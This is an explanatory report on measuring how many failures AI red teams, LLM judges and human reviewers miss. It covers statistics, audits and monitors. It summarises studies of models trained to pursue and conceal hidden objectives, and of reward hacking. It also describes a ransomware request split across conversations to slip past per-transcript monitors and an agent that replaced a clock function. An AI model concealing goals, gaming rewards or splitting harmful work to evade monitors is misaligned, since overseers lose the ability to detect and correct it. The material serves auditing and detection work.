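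Suppose reviewers confirm 38 of 40 planted failures in a short queue and 28 of 40 in a long one. Estimated recall is 95% in the short queue (95% interval about 83% to 99%) and 70% in the long one (about 55% to 82%). The team can be fairly confident that recall has fallen, but not that it is below the 74% break-even point. To determine that, they would need roughly 500 planted failures in the long queue, which would take over 80 hours to review at 10 minutes each. Few teams could spare the time, though they could pool results over several releases if the reviewers and the type of queue stayed similar.

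Planted failures tend to make reviewers look better than they are, just as failures from earlier rounds do for a judge. Adding 40 planted failures would also raise the share of real failures in the loose queue from 15% to 21%, which may make reviewers more alert. Keeping the share at 15% would require adding 220 known false flags as well, and reviewers would need 43 hours to check the 260 extra items.

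### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Planting failures is also the best-tested way to reduce how often people miss rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped them find more of the other targets, with hardly any false alarms. The extra trials worked equally well whether they were spread through the session or grouped in one block where half the displays had a target.

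The benefit was larger for targets that resembled the planted ones, so a red team would need planted examples from every severe category. Even those may do little for a failure mode that nobody has seen before. In a further experiment, the benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common rather than from the feedback. The participants were students looking for letters, so the benefit could be quite different in size for transcripts.

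Similar evidence supports batches with more real cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, so a team that uses them should track how many false flags its reviewers confirm. The strict flags already form such a batch, since 41% of them are real.

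Limits on queue length have only indirect support. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted the system more readily. If every alert removed was insignificant, the share worth heeding rose from 8% to 32%, so higher acceptance would not prove that clinicians were reading more carefully. A daily limit per reviewer is still sensible if it gives reviewers the ten minutes each check needs, but a limit on the whole queue discards failures.

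The evidence for fixed short shifts is weaker than their long history suggests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study in which baggage screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they chose, detected as many simulated threats as those on 20-minute shifts. They recommend letting breast-screening experts choose the length of their own sessions. For reviewers who read disturbing material, breaks and rotation to other work are reasonable health precautions, whether or not they improve accuracy.

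No study has directly tested severity-first ordering. It makes sense because reviewers are least tired when they check the failures that matter most. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, which suggests that reviewers can give some failures priority. But prevalence affected performance more strongly than reward did. A batch of doubtful severe flags may contain very few real failures, so planted failures are most needed in that batch.

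Adding reviewers may not reduce misses if the team decides by majority vote. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual labellers missed 51.1% of the real cases when only 10% of the items were real, and combining more judgements did not reduce the misses. If labellers with that miss rate made independent errors, a majority of three would miss 51.6% of real cases, while two would miss only 26% if either could keep a case open. The second rule lets through more false findings, so a team might reserve it for severe flags and send every disagreement to a third person.

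## Estimating how many failures were missed

Planting known failures in the review queue helps estimate how many real failures reviewers overlook, but not how many never reached the queue. The review log can't be used to estimate that number either. Because of verification bias, the log covers only outputs the judge flagged, so recall calculated from it is always 100%, however many failures the judge missed.

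The missing number has to come from outside the queue. There are four ways to estimate it, and they cover different losses.

| Estimate | Missed failures it covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random check of unflagged transcripts | Those the judge passed over | Readers recognise a failure when they see one transcript |
| Planted failures | Those lost at any stage | Planted failures are as hard to find as natural ones |
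| Overlap between teams | Those that neither team found | The teams' finds are independent |
| Recall on known issues | Repeats of old failures | New failures resemble old ones |

### Random checks of unflagged transcripts

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search a large collection for relevant documents that they must hand to the other side. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile *elusion*, and estimate it by reading a random sample from that pile. In a US case published on FindLaw, a court ordered Deal Genius to run an elusion test, hand over any relevant documents it found, and disclose the sizes of the pile and the sample. A red team could report the sizes of its own unreviewed pile and sample alongside its findings.

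At the loose threshold, the judge in the invented batch leaves 9,415 transcripts unflagged, 10 of which are failures. A random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts has a nearly 60% chance of containing no failures. If failures make up a share *e* of the unflagged transcripts, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is about (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When a sample contains none, the 95% upper bound on *e* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*.

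If a sample of 500 contains no failures, the upper bound on missed failures is about 0.6% of the pile, or 56. The judge flagged 90 failures, so its recall could be as low as 90/146, or 62%. Its true recall is 90%, but the sample is too small to show that.

To claim at least 80% recall, the team would have to rule out more than 22 missed failures, or 0.24% of the pile. That would take a sample of about 1,250 transcripts with no failures. Even with this judge, a sample that size would have no failures only about 24% of the time. If it had one failure, the upper bound would be 36 missed failures and recall could be as low as 72%.

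Reading 1,250 transcripts at 10 minutes each takes 208 hours, more than twice as long as checking the whole loose queue. The work would probably take longer, because reviewers have no suspect passage to go straight to in an unflagged transcript. At 24 minutes for a full reading, the sample would take 500 hours.

Elusion tests work better when relevant items are common. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of document-review specialists, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 unread documents contains three relevant ones. Elusion is then between 0.06% and 0.81%, and recall is between 83% and 99%. These figures imply that the lawyers had found about 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread, or 25 unread for each one found. The red team has 105 unread items for each failure flagged, so an elusion of 0.81%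 would mean a recall of only 54%.

A standard sample size is therefore a poor guide. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. For the red team's unflagged transcripts, that margin equals 188 transcripts, more than the total number of failures in the batch.

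Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes it easier to find missed failures. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold and contain eight of the 10 failures. If the team reads 250 of these and 250 of the rest, it has about a 91% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 42% for a uniform sample of 500. But the upper bound on missed failures is weaker, because even if the 250 from the rest are clean, the rest could still contain up to 100 failures. A team should sample near the threshold if it wants examples to improve its judge, and evenly across the unflagged transcripts if it needs an upper bound for the release decision.

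Neither sample is likely to include a rare failure that the judge scored at zero, like the run in METR's dataset where an agent replaced the clock function.

### Failures that reviewers rejected

An elusion sample also leaves out real failures that the judge flagged and a reviewer rejected. In the earlier example, tired reviewers recognise 70% of the 90 real failures in the loose queue and so confirm 63. Even if the elusion sample gave the exact number of unflagged failures, 10, the team would calculate recall as 63/73, or 86%. True recall is 63/100, or 63%, because the reviewers also rejected 27 real failures.

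This gap can be large. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) studied document reviews in Irish litigation, and they call the assumption that reviewers mark everything correctly "pure fiction". According to ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, elusion samples overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five of their comparisons. In one, the elusion sample put recall at 91%, while a sample that included the reviewed documents put it at 55%.

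Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a newer study by the law firm Redgrave, in which 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents using ranking software. The elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection without seeing the reviewers' decisions, and recall turned out to be 64%.

The ACEDS article's author works for a document-review vendor and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on his interests, and courts in two large US cases have required samples from the documents reviewers accepted, from those they rejected and from those they never read.

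When a red team's reviewers are tired, sampling the flags they rejected finds missed failures faster than sampling unflagged transcripts. Assuming the reviewers confirm no false flags, they reject 522 flags, of which 27 (about 5%) are real failures. A random sample of 100 rejected flags would take under 17 hours to check and contain about five real failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in 100 unflagged transcripts.

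### Planted failures

Sampling transcripts can't reveal failures that no attack provoked. To account for these in the estimate, a developer can train a failure into a copy of the model and test whether the whole process of attack and triage finds it.

Anthropic tried this in 2025, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Reward models score a model's answers during training. The group trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. The model also exploited the other five.

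Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Teams 1 and 2 could use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

| Team | Access | What it found | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | The objective, through an internal feature linked to reward-model bias | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | The objective, after listing odd behaviours and tracing them to a similar feature | 31 |
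| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | The objective, by searching the training data for suspicious names and phrases | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Under 15% of the behaviours, and not the objective | Over 70 |

A red team that only sends prompts has the same access as team 4. Three of the four teams succeeded, but that isn't a recall of 75%, because all four were looking for one planted objective and they differed in size, skill and access.

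All three successful teams found the invented documents in the training data. Marks and colleagues warn that these documents may have made the task unrealistically easy, since real training data may never describe a model's objective. But they had also trained the model to conceal its objective, which may have made the objective harder to find than a natural one.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at most at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

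| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Free text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's turn, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
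| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scoring is generous because a run can succeed with only one correct guess out of ten, and a developer who followed up all ten might waste effort on the other nine. A more capable investigator might do better, so the comparison between tools is more useful than the absolute rates.

How the failures were planted mattered about as much as the choice of tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A developer could more than double its measured recall by planting failures in a way that makes them easier to find.

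Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind is closest to future models. They also note that such narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find. A process that catches a planted failure may therefore have relied on traces that natural failures don't leave. A miss is probably more informative, because a process that misses a planted failure would probably also miss natural ones that are equally subtle.

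Even with realistic planted failures, the estimate would be rough. Suppose a team finds 12 of 15 planted failure modes and 58 natural ones. Its estimated recall is 80%, which implies about 73 natural failure modes in total. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 55% to 93%, so the total could be from 62 to 106.

### Auditors that depend on their context

The result also depends on what information the automated auditor has. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this with Petri. One model generates a scenario and simulates the user and the tools, while other models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. They used four pairings of auditor and target, with 20 runs for most combinations of pairing and context.

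Average reward-hacking scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another when the auditor had a real codebase for inspiration. The other two pairings scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. Transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase seems to have come from the benchmark's abstract, since the abstract without any transcripts also raised scores. The transcripts made no difference when the same behaviour was described differently.

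Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, but the reward-hacking result is a good reason to distrust results from a single set-up. A developer that added a codebase to make its audits more realistic could see scores fall and wrongly conclude that its model had improved. Recall on planted failures also applies only to the set-up that produced it, so the audit of the real model should use the same set-up.

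### Overlap between independent teams

Two teams that attack the same model separately can estimate the total number of failures from the overlap in their findings. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 40 failure modes, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding the others, its own 30 findings are also 30% of the total:

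total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 failures (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 of 100 still unfound. The estimate is imprecise because the teams share only 12 findings, and the 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 130.

The formula assumes that a failure mode the first team found is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second team's search. But some failures are easy to find, and both teams will tend to find those. Suppose the model has 200 failure modes, 20 easy and 180 hard. The first team finds 16 easy and 24 hard ones, and the second finds 12 easy and 18 hard ones. On average, they would share 9.6 of the easy ones and 2.4 of the hard ones, which again makes 12. The formula still gives 100, half the true total, so it implies that the teams have found 58% of the failure modes when they have found 29%.

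In AuditBench, some behaviors were much harder to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. Two teams that relied on chat would probably both find the first behavior and might both miss the second. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified them in 37 and 41 runs respectively, so a second team using different tools would be more likely to find what the first missed.

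Other errors make the estimate too high. If one team concentrates on cyberattacks and the other on self-harm, they will share few findings even if both are thorough. If reviewers fail to match four of the 12 shared failure modes, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 150. False findings also raise the estimate, because two teams are unlikely to make the same false finding unless they use similar judges. If 10 of the first team's findings and 6 of the second's were false, and all 12 shared ones were real, the corrected estimate would be 60.

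The teams should verify their findings and merge duplicates before comparing lists. If they searched the same areas with similar methods, it is safest to treat the estimate of missed failures as a minimum.

### Recall on known issues

The easiest way to estimate how many failures a judge misses is to run it on failures that people have already confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's code reviewer this way, using bugs that an earlier reviewing model had raised and people had verified. Even with little computation, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs, and it found more in human-written code than in code written by Codex.

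This test set omits bugs that both models overlook. Trębacz and colleagues also point out that the test can't show whether a new issue raised by the reviewer is correct. A high score on known issues is good evidence that a judge can still catch old failures after a change to its prompt, but it doesn't show whether the judge can catch new kinds.

Known issues are more useful when they come from people outside the process. Suppose users report 20 failure modes in the months after a release, and the red team had confirmed eight of them beforehand. Recall is then 40%, measured against a set that includes failures the red team's attacks never provoked. This estimate comes too late for that release but can inform the next one. It may understate recall, since users can't report failures that the developer fixed before release. It also leaves out failures that users don't notice or choose not to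 report.

### Failures spread across several transcripts

Reviewers who read one transcript at a time will miss some failures. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, give the example of a ransomware attack that a user splits between conversations. In one conversation the user asks for a script that encrypts files, and in another for a page that demands payment, and either request could pass as ordinary work.

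Stein and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested monitors on collections in which six such transcripts were among about 120 or 600. A monitor that read each transcript separately had an average precision near zero on the larger biology collections. Their system, Meerkat, groups similar transcripts and has an agent search the groups for combinations that break a written rule. It scored 0.142 with the model Qwen3.5, which is low, but random order would score about 0.01 because only 1% of the transcripts belonged to the attack.

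Meerkat also examined 364 real transcripts from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, and found that the entry's developers had slipped answers to the agent in instruction files. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model cut the pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would move the entry from first place to 14th.

An elusion test doesn't protect against attacks split across several transcripts. A reviewer could read 500 unflagged transcripts, correctly label each one harmless, and calculate a bound that doesn't cover split attacks. If six of the 9,415 unflagged transcripts belonged to one attack, a random sample of 500 would include two or more of them less than 4% of the time. The team should instead sample whole groups, such as all transcripts from one simulated user or one attack goal. It also has to include split requests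 among its attacks, because otherwise the transcripts won't contain any.

### Thresholds that let more failures through

An estimate of missed failures can go out of date when a team adjusts its threshold to a new prevalence. For example, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which lung-cancer patients will die within two years. The triage system cleared low-risk patients without review and sent the rest to a doctor. Its designers aimed for the true outcome to be among those the system marked as plausible for 90% of patients.

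Deaths were rarer in the new group of patients than in the training group, so Li and colleagues corrected the model's scores for the lower prevalence. This reduced the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%, but the system now cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The overall figure, which had a target of 90%, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. A second model, based on scans, cleared about 41% of those who died with or without the correction, so the correction isn't always the cause. The data included only 28 deaths among 123 patients, and the results varied widely between random splits.

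The problem did not show in the overall figure because all the permitted errors can fall on the rare group. If a share α of all cases may be wrong and a share *p* are failures, the guarantee covers only 1 − α/*p* of the failures. With α at 10% and deaths making up 22.8% of cases, it covers 56% of the deaths. In the invented batch, where *p* is 1%, the same target would guarantee nothing. Covering 80% of the failures in that batch would require an overall error rate of 0.2% or less.

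Setting a separate threshold for the rare group reduced the share of dying patients cleared without review to 1.7%, but doctors then had to review 95.6% of all patients. This method needs at least nine labelled cases from the rare group to set a threshold at the 10% level. In a batch of 10,000 with a prevalence of 0.1%, the loose threshold would flag nine real failures. Setting the new threshold would use all nine, leaving none to test it. A red team that changes its threshold after a round of fixes therefore needs fresh labels, and may have to pool them over several batches.

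### Forecasting failures too rare for the batch

Even a perfect review of 10,000 transcripts will miss failures that are too rare to appear in them. A failure that occurs once in a million responses has about a 1% chance of appearing in the batch. A service that answers a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 such failures in that time.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of rare failures from prompts that have not yet caused one. For each prompt, they measure the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many responses or, with less compute, calculate the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful output. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

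Under their method, each tenfold increase in prompts divides the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives −2.67 and then −1.78, so the worst prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

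Tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings tested for the worst prompt, 72% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

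When a team samples many responses to one prompt, a judge's false positives can outnumber the rare real failures, as they can with repeated attacks. The team would need a person to check the flagged responses, or a fixed target text whose probability it can compute directly from the model.

The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Attackers who learn from failed attempts will send different kinds, so the risk from them could be much higher than forecast. Each forecast covers one behaviour that the team has already defined, so the forecasts leave out kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test.
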